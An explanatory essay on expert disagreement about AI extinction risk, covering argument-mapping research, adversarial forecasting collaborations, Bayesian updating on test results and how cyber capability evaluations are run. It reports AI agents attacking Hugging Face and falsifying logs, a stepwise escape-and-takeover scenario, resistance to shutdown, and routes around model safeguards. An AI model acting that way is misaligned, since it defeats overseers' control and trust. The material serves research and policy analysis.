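Forecasts are the root of disagreements more than twice as often as their share of the arguments would predict, and facts about half as often. The pattern varies by topic. In the debate about jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the roots. In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions appeared more often than expected, though the sample was too small to be sure. This variation is some reassurance that the method does not produce the same answer for every text. An adversarial collaboration between people on opposite sides of the AI risk debate also traced their differences mainly to forecasts and causal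 models rather than morals.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Two doctoral students checked the extraction step and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. For the later steps, in which the models classified each disagreement and judged whether it was a root, Koçak and colleagues report mainly how often the models agreed with each other. Forecasts and causal beliefs are often hard to tell apart, so a different set of models might well divide the two-thirds differently between those categories. The models also inferred about a third of the causal premises. The sample includes only guests whom one host chose to interview, and an argument from 2019 can be paired with one from 2026.

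The study also relies on what people said in public. A guest who privately cares more about winning a technological race than about a small risk of disaster has good reason to talk about forecasts instead. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated values, and that such values had months to surface during the adversarial collaboration. But the models can recover only the values an argument needs in order to make sense, so they miss any that a speaker has kept out of it.

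### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One pair of opposing experts is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent AI.

LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects engineers to build systems as smart as a cat before they build smarter ones, and to add guardrails along the way, much as they made turbojets safe through decades of refinement. He therefore expects no single moment at which a machine takes over. He also thinks many groups will have advanced AI at the same time, so good systems can be used to counter rogue ones. If someone uses AI to manipulate people, he expects the targets' own AI assistants to filter out the attempt like spam.

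Yampolskiy argues that permanent control would require something like a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has done with any complex system. Mathematical verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code where nobody is checking. He adds that humanity could not recover from an existential failure the way a company can recover from an ordinary security failure.

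Koçak and colleagues find seven disagreements between the two arguments, of which three are roots:

- Will capabilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
- Can a world with many good AI systems recover from the failure of a bad one? (a causal belief)
- Does the historical pattern, in which countermeasures follow every breakthrough, apply to a disaster that allows no recovery? (a fact)

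The other four questions all depend on the forecast about gradual growth. They include whether developers can reliably build obedience into a system and whether a more capable system is easier or harder to control. If Yampolskiy came to expect slow, stepwise progress, or LeCun came to expect a sudden jump, most of their technical disagreement would go away.

The analysis makes the dispute easier to follow, but parts of it are debatable. It classifies the question about historical countermeasures as factual, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could accept the same history and still disagree about whether it is a good guide to AI. Both this question and the one about recovery rely on Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, so the two roots of the dispute may be one. Their conclusions may also be compatible. Nobody can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail, and people still fly. LeCun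 could likewise grant that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and still maintain that the risk is manageable, though Yampolskiy would answer that a plane crash does not kill all of humanity.

### The main positions

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree widely about the risks of future AI models, but most people in the debate hold one of a few positions, and some combine them.

The first position is that AI will advance rapidly and that loss of control is a serious risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer, and that developers must slow it so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarizes his two reasons: AI is getting better at developing more advanced AI, which could carry progress beyond what people can understand and control, and OpenAI's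 agents have already carried out an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face. This position depends mainly on the belief that there is a feedback loop in which each generation of models helps to build the next.

People who share that belief disagree greatly about the likely outcome. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea that doom is inevitable "a false and self-fulfilling belief" and criticized quasi-religious ways of thinking about the danger. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he considers the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

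The history of other technologies supports LeCun's position that progress will be gradual and countermeasures will keep pace. But AI moved on to harder things before reaching the level of a cat, which is a problem for his position. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, as a sign of how fast the frontier is moving. LeCun could reply that such systems still lack a cat's grasp of the physical world. His new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" to provide it, and he expects them to displace language models from their dominant role, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. But a system can cause damage on the internet without understanding the physical world.

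Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and institutions to adopt them. Methods can improve in months, but hospitals, banks and armies change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They also expect organizations to find many ways to keep AI systems in check during that time, including audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may access. They therefore want governments to build resilience to many kinds of failure rather than try to stop the spread of capable models.

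If they are right that the danger depends on how people deploy a model and what defences surround it, evaluations that test only the model will struggle to settle the argument, because they leave out most of what determines the danger. They give the example of a model that writes a persuasive email. The model has no information about whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, so they think the recipient's email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. Their argument seems strongest for harms that require wide adoption, and weaker for cyberattacks, where a single agent with internet access does not need any institution to adopt it. They would answer that defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses.

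Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, similarly argues that a very intelligent machine would run into planning rules, lawsuits and public anger long before it could remake the planet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, which summarizes an article of his. He still worries about AI, but the scenario he considers most plausible is one that a capability test would hardly detect, in which job losses, misinformation, polarization and artificial companionship slowly wear society down.

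The last position is an objection to method. Michael Vermeer, who studies science policy at RAND, says some predictions of extinction rest on so many unverifiable assumptions that the discussion resembles one about faith, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which draws on an analysis in *Nature*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raised the same objection when she told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, which separates them from religious ones. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument earlier on Fridman's podcast.

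Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* offers a precedent for assessing such claims better. In 1942, physicists working towards the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. The example supports the demand for evidence, but it also shows why AI is harder, since the physicists had a theory from which to work out what to calculate and nobody has an equivalent theory of what a much more capable model would do.

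The complaint is too strong if it means that nobody can examine these scenarios at all, as Vermeer himself helped to show. In his 2025 Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he promised readers that "a little math" would make extinction look difficult. The RAND analysis that Mediafax describes looked at nuclear weapons, biotechnology and deliberate changes to the atmosphere. It found that extinction through nuclear war was not feasible in the scenarios it covered, but it could not rule out extinction through the other two. An AI system would also need considerable power to act in the physical world, and people might notice and stop it in time.

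Some scenarios can also be split into steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, described on the podcast how a misaligned system could find security flaws, reach the internet from the computers it was training on, hide its escape, improve itself unobserved and finally kill everyone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs have since done something like two of these steps. This makes the early steps look much less speculative, but it is little evidence for the last one, where the physical obstacles are.

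Some of those obstacles are biological. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick someone into making and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that biological parts do not assemble themselves. He said the sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, or the process fails. Both could be right, because Larsen is talking about an AI that does not exist and Xing is talking about how biology works for anyone who tries it now.

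### The dispute of September 2026

These positions became public after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that their employees sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that staff believe this and put the chance of extinction above 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

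Some news reports changed Hubinger's estimate. He put the risk at 10% over ten years, as *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) also reports. The Irish Times gave the date as 2030, apparently by combining his figure with Coxon's "end of the decade", and The Korea Times attributed the 10% to Coxon. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is a little over 1% a year, while 10% by 2030 would be roughly two and a half times that.

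Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The heads of the leading American laboratories thus agreed that capabilities are advancing faster than safety work, though Musk's brief reply commits him to very little. Amodei also proposed that companies give outside evaluators continuing access to check their models and safety practices, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do so.

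LeCun gave the opposite view in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said he is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity, and he called Amodei "deluded". De Agostini reports that LeCun fears extinction less than regulatory capture, in which dominant companies use the alarm to obtain rules that shut out smaller rivals.

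Financial motives don't explain much of this disagreement, although Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and LeCun runs a company that is betting against language models. Coxon said he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. LeCun thinks telling people that AI can kill them is the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which is at least consistent with his view that Amodei sincerely believes it can.

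Their argument about Hugging Face is more revealing, because they accept the same basic facts. Amodei considers the agents' attack severe misalignment, and an early example of a problem that will get worse as models improve. LeCun says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blames OpenAI for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. They disagree about what caused the attack, and therefore about what it implies about the next model. Knowing what instructions the agents had might help, but they would probably still disagree, because bad sandboxes and misaligned agents can both be part of the cause.

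Some of the September forecasts will be hard to check even after their dates have passed. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet by joining hijacked computers into one network. This is far more specific than a percentage for extinction, and its deadline is September 2027, but he said only that it could happen unless companies put more safeguards in place. If it does not happen, he can credit the safeguards, and LeCun can say that it was never going to. Humanity's survival would also do little to prove Hubinger's estimate wrong, because even he thinks humanity will probably survive the decade.

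Others disagreed about what can be inferred from present models. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review saw no realistic path from today's capabilities to human extinction, while another was more cautious because developments once dismissed as speculation have since happened. The second contributor was considering how well people have predicted later models, and given that record, the absence of a path today is not very reassuring.

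### Where test results can help

Of the root disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found over existential risk, about two-thirds concern causal beliefs or forecasts, and only 19% concern facts. A capability evaluation produces a fact about an existing model, not a causal belief or a forecast. Even the 19% probably overstates the share that evaluations could address, because it includes historical questions such as the one about countermeasures.

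Koçak and colleagues expect people to update forecasts as evidence accumulates, and think critical tests can narrow causal disagreements. But the two sides differ over the reasoning that connects the tested model to a later one. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can escape from a well-built sandbox. Amodei would probably take this as a sign of worse to come, while LeCun might respond that the sandbox needs to be better. The result would be stronger evidence against LeCun's view if he had said in advance how good a sandbox had to be.

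Tests should help more with deliberate misuse. LeCun claimed on the podcast that a language model gives no meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond what search engines and libraries already provide. The claim is about existing models, and evaluators can check it by giving some volunteers a model and others only the internet. It is not among his seven disagreements with Yampolskiy, because Yampolskiy's argument does not depend on it. A trial that proved LeCun wrong would remove one of his reasons for calling the risks manageable, but it would not affect their disagreement about control.

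Belfield's examples were biological and cyber misuse. The podcast figures come from a debate about human extinction, so they may understate how much evaluations could help resolve the disagreement he had in mind. They apply better to the argument over loss of control, where a test is unlikely to change many minds unless the two sides have agreed beforehand which result would count against each side.

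## How a test result changes opposing beliefs

Two people can accept the same test result, reason about it correctly and end up further apart than they began. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each person's conclusion depends separately on how confident they were beforehand and how much they think the result proves.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose evaluators report that a new model can copy itself onto other computers. Someone might think that such a report had a 50% chance of appearing if the world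 is heading for an AI catastrophe, and a 5% chance if it is not. For that person the likelihood ratio is 10. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 makes the hypothesis more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

### One result, two starting points

Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%. Their odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, so the worried person's odds are about 208 times the sceptic's. If both assign the evaluators' report a likelihood ratio of 10, the worried person's odds rise to 2.5, a probability of 71%, and the sceptic's rise to about 0.012, a probability of 1.2%.

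| Results seen | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reassuring (ratio 0.1) | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 |
| None | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| One worrying (ratio 10) | 71% | 1.2% | 70.2 |
| Two worrying | 96% | 10.7% | 85.4 |
| Three worrying | 99.6% | 55% | 45.0 |
| Four worrying | 99.96% | 92% | 7.6 |
| Five worrying | 99.996% | 99.2% | 0.8 |

One worrying result more than triples the gap between the two people's probabilities, although both have learned the same thing from it. The ratio between their odds is 208 in every row because each result multiplies both people's odds by the same number. Their probabilities end up close together only once the evidence is strong enough to outweigh both starting points, which here takes four or five results.

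Those results also have to be independent. If five tests all use the same unrealistic sandbox, the last four add little to the first.

### When people read the result differently

So far both people have agreed about what the result means. Suppose instead that the sceptic takes the detection of this ability in a test as a sign that the evaluators are good, and so thinks the report is twice as likely if catastrophe is not coming. The sceptic's likelihood ratio is then 0.5. The worried person's probability of catastrophe still rises to 71%, but the sceptic's falls to 0.06%, and the ratio between their odds grows from 208 to about 4,160. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and more results of the same kind would push them further apart.

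If they swap readings of the same report, the worried person's estimate falls to 11%, the sceptic's rises to 1.2%, and the ratio between their odds shrinks to about 10. So whether a test narrows a dispute can depend more on how each side interprets the result than on the score. Amodei and LeCun had this kind of disagreement over the attack on Hugging Face.

As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, the economist Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians must reach the same conclusion if they start from identical prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. The theorem does not rule out lasting disagreement about AI, because people who argue about it start from different priors and often doubt each other's reasoning as well.

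### Eight weeks of argument

The figures of 20% and 0.12% come from an experiment in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute published the report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024, and the team later published the work in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). They used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and then agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

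The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament, which produced the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, changed neither side's views much. Some readers suspected that the sceptics had never properly engaged with the case for concern.

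Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recruited fewer people and asked each to do more. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

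They were forecasting the risk of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median odds changed by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's by a factor of 0.75. A single result with a likelihood ratio of 10 would have changed either group's odds far more. Even this convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, roughly in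 line with Aumann's theorem, but still finished below where they had started.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, because in a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as that side did itself. The strict definition of catastrophe does not explain it either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

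Such stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

The two camps may disagree less about policy than about probability. One sceptic, under the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to treat a 1% chance of mass death differently from a 25% chance. In the worked example, one worrying result raises the sceptic's estimate above 1%. People who think like Gus might then support the same precautions as someone whose estimate is 71%, even though the result had tripled the gap between their forecasts.

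### Measuring what a question is worth

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 cruxes. They turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which would have an answer by about 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, and scored every question in two ways.

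"Value of information" is the amount that one person expects to learn from the answer. It is the expected improvement in the person's log score, a measure of accuracy that takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Write U for the catastrophe, C for a yes to the crux question, and K(p, q) for the improvement from replacing a forecast of q with a forecast of p when p is right:

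K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

value of information = P(C) × K(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U if not C), P(U))

Statisticians call K the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Logarithms to base 10 reproduce the published figures.

In one of the report's illustrations, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it does not. The value of the question to her is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the question is worth about 2% as much. The concerned group's best questions for 2030 were about as good as this one.

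Alice's two possible future beliefs, weighted by their chances, must average out to the 20% she holds now, because anyone who expects to become more worried on balance should be more worried already. During a call, one sceptic guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, realized that their present forecast must be too low, and raised it tenfold. For the same reason, someone at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that any test will move them above 1%.

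The answers to some questions would not have changed a forecaster's risk estimate. *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public store of the project's data and code, includes the example of a sceptic called Eve, whose risk estimate was 3%. She saw a 15% chance that AI would be behind at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and that a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her risk estimate would have stayed at 3% whether or not this happened. Evidence about cyberattacks can matter a great deal for national security without changing anyone's view of extinction risk.

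"Value of discrimination" is the amount by which two people expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by adding K in both directions, which simplifies to:

disagreement = (p − q) × log(odds of p ÷ odds of q)

This measure of disagreement multiplies the two gaps from the worked example, in probability and in odds. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. The expected disagreement depends on the chance of a yes, which the formula calculates from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive value means the two people expect to converge, and a negative one means they expect to diverge.

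Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, were the median pair on the question about METR's findings:

| | Blake | Yael | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, as forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 0.4928 |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 0.6961 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 0.4010 |

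Their combined chance of a yes is 22.17%. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report that this would shrink the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but they apply a reduction calculated on a logarithmic scale to a gap in percentage points. Weighting the percentage-point gaps directly gives about 21.7. By either calculation, the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by about one point out of 23.

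### The question about METR

The full question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The evidence had to come from real conditions or a close simulation. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 would have converged more after learning the answer to one of the two versions of this question than to any other question for 2030. The next best question would have produced the most convergence for only seven pairs.

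It did well because it addresses what each camp doubts in the other's argument. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments that AI will seek power, but they would take a demonstration seriously. Their median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. The concerned participants expected such abilities to emerge, so several more years without them would be mildly reassuring and would lower their median from 25% to about 23%.

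Most of the expected convergence comes from that small fall, because both camps thought METR would probably not find the abilities. The median sceptic gave it a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. A positive finding would move the sceptics much more, but it adds little to the expected convergence because it is weighted by their 1%.

The concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would worry more because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would worry less because the finding would show that evaluators could detect such abilities in time. The question could therefore be a good crux for one pair of participants but leave another pair's disagreement unchanged or widen it.

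Whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was a poor crux. A yes would have left the median risk estimates at 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants. AI has now solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. The median sceptic had given a yes a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics were the better forecasters on this question. Whether governments would require models to be tested before deployment had no value as a crux for the median member of either camp, presumably because little can be learned from a rule about what the tests will find.

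These rankings come from only 22 people and partly reflect chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the participants, a few of the concerned group's top questions kept their places, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. The project also could not show how people would react to several surprises together, since participants judged one question at a time. The five per cent figure applies to a single question, and a series of strong results could have a much larger effect, as the worked example shows.

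### What they disagreed about in the longer run

Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

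Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

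The sceptics and the concerned participants nearly agree about the next thousand years, so much of their disagreement about this century is about timing. The sceptics expected that various remaining jobs would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that powerful systems would take time to come into wide use. The concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world by paying, tricking or blackmailing people.

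They also disagreed about the goals an AI might have. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence, and that humans would be an obstacle. Sceptics accepted that this could happen but thought only a small share of the many possible goals were harmful. The median probability given for an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12% among concerned participants and 0.02% among sceptics. The groups also differed on how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond to early signs of danger.

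A disagreement about how to reason underlay these forecasts. The sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, while the concerned participants thought survival would require a long series of things to go right. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. This disagreement is more fundamental than the differences in forecasts and causal beliefs that Koçak and colleagues found to underlie most such disputes, and no single test of a model would settle it.

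Participants disagreed even about whether rapid economic growth would be a sign of higher or lower risk. They considered the possibility that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to cause such growth would be dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control it.

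### What a test needs in order to narrow a dispute

A test result can change opposing beliefs only if both sides accept the test as valid before they know the result. The project's most divisive question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, Riley, who was concerned, would have dropped from 30% to 15%, while Claire, a sceptic, would have stayed at 0.0000001%. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each camp trusted people who already reasoned as it did, so a test that relies on the judgement of one camp's experts is less likely to persuade the other camp.

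The METR question is better, but it leaves the evaluator to decide what counts as "effective". It is also unclear how hard the model must be to shut down. It might be enough for the model to rent servers from several companies, so that a new copy starts whenever someone deletes an old one, or it might have to break into well-guarded data centres. James, a sceptic, had already objected that the answer to whether a model has the abilities might be "Yes, but only barely". Evaluators can answer that objection in advance by fixing the task and the pass mark.

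A test result also can't help anyone choose between the two camps unless they predicted different results. An official with no view of her own could compare the probabilities each camp gave to the actual result. If METR finds the abilities, she should favour the concerned camp by 25 to 1. If the deadline passes without such a finding, she should favour the sceptics by only 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1.

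Designing such a test is hard, as consciousness researchers found when they tried to test rival theories against each other. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes how a theory may predict an experiment's result only with extra assumptions, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Researchers can also compromise on a test that every theory makes a prediction about but that is not central to any of them. An AI evaluation could fail in the same way if the two sides agreed on a benchmark that both considered fair but neither considered important.

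People have to say before the test how much each possible result would change their minds, including a null result. Otherwise they can see the score first and then decide how strongly it favors either view. Stating a single probability is not enough, because a risk estimate of 0.12% can rest on solid evidence of safety or be a guess. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

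Even sincere commitments about how to respond to a result can be unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues twice asked participants to estimate the risk of catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. Concerned participants gave a median of 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The second median was lower than their starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also rarely expected new policies to change their estimates much, but several lowered them within weeks when governments began to take notice. People's stated responses to a result therefore need checking against what they do when a real one arrives, as forecasters have since had to do with a biology trial.

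## How a capability evaluation is run

Besides agreeing on a task and a pass mark in advance, as the question about METR required, evaluators have to decide whose attack they are worried about, which version of the model to test, how much help to give it and whom to compare it with. These decisions are easiest to follow in cybersecurity, where a model can do the whole job on a computer and a program can often check whether it succeeded.

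### From a threat to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given actor could cause a given harm and where AI would help. For example, a criminal gang with modest skills might shut down a hospital's network. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the gang's money, skills and access to a ladder with missing rungs. AI can supply some of what the gang lacks, but a state hacking unit may already have it, so the same model can matter a great deal to one group and little to another.

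Evaluators then choose how much of the attack to test. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body, describes three common approaches. The first, which takes the fewest resources, is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is no more capable, the developer can stop testing. Otherwise, evaluators can test for a particular skill that experts think attackers need but lack, or simulate a large part of the attack from beginning to end.

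The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does both of these in cybersecurity. Its "narrow" tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a piece of software does without seeing its source code. Many such tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for a set of 70:

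| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI published its first public summary of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, after testing more than 30 systems over two years. The report's difficulty labels are rough, with apprentice tasks corresponding to less than one year of experience. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By 2025 they completed 50% on average, and that year AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task.

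A model that does well on puzzles may still be unable to carry out an attack, so AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to plan a long series of actions and recover from its mistakes. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model that completed each step 95% of the time and could not retry would finish the attack only 19% of the time, because 0.95<sup>32</sup> is about 0.19. Real agents can retry, but they also have to remember what they have learned and decide what to do next.

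In the 2025 report, models had mostly managed only the easiest of the first three stages of a nine-stage range. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones".

### Which model, and how much help

Companies usually release models with safeguards that refuse or block dangerous requests. Evaluators can leave these on to measure roughly what a member of the public could get from the model, or turn them off to measure what the model itself can do. Testing without safeguards matters because safeguards can fail. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the expert effort this took for biological requests rose from ten minutes for one system to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

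"Without safeguards" can also mean several things. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI (now CAISSI) turned off American models' outer filters but left in place the refusals they had learned in training. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, so CAISI ran it on its own servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai, the Chinese developer, seemed to give that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

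Even a model's name may not identify which version was tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute received a later version of Mythos Preview that did better than the version it had already tested. The later version solved the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had solved "Cooling Tower" before.

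The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators write instructions, supply software tools and build a "scaffold", the program that lets the model use the tools and keep working. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget that an ordinary one needed. On mathematics tests, CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

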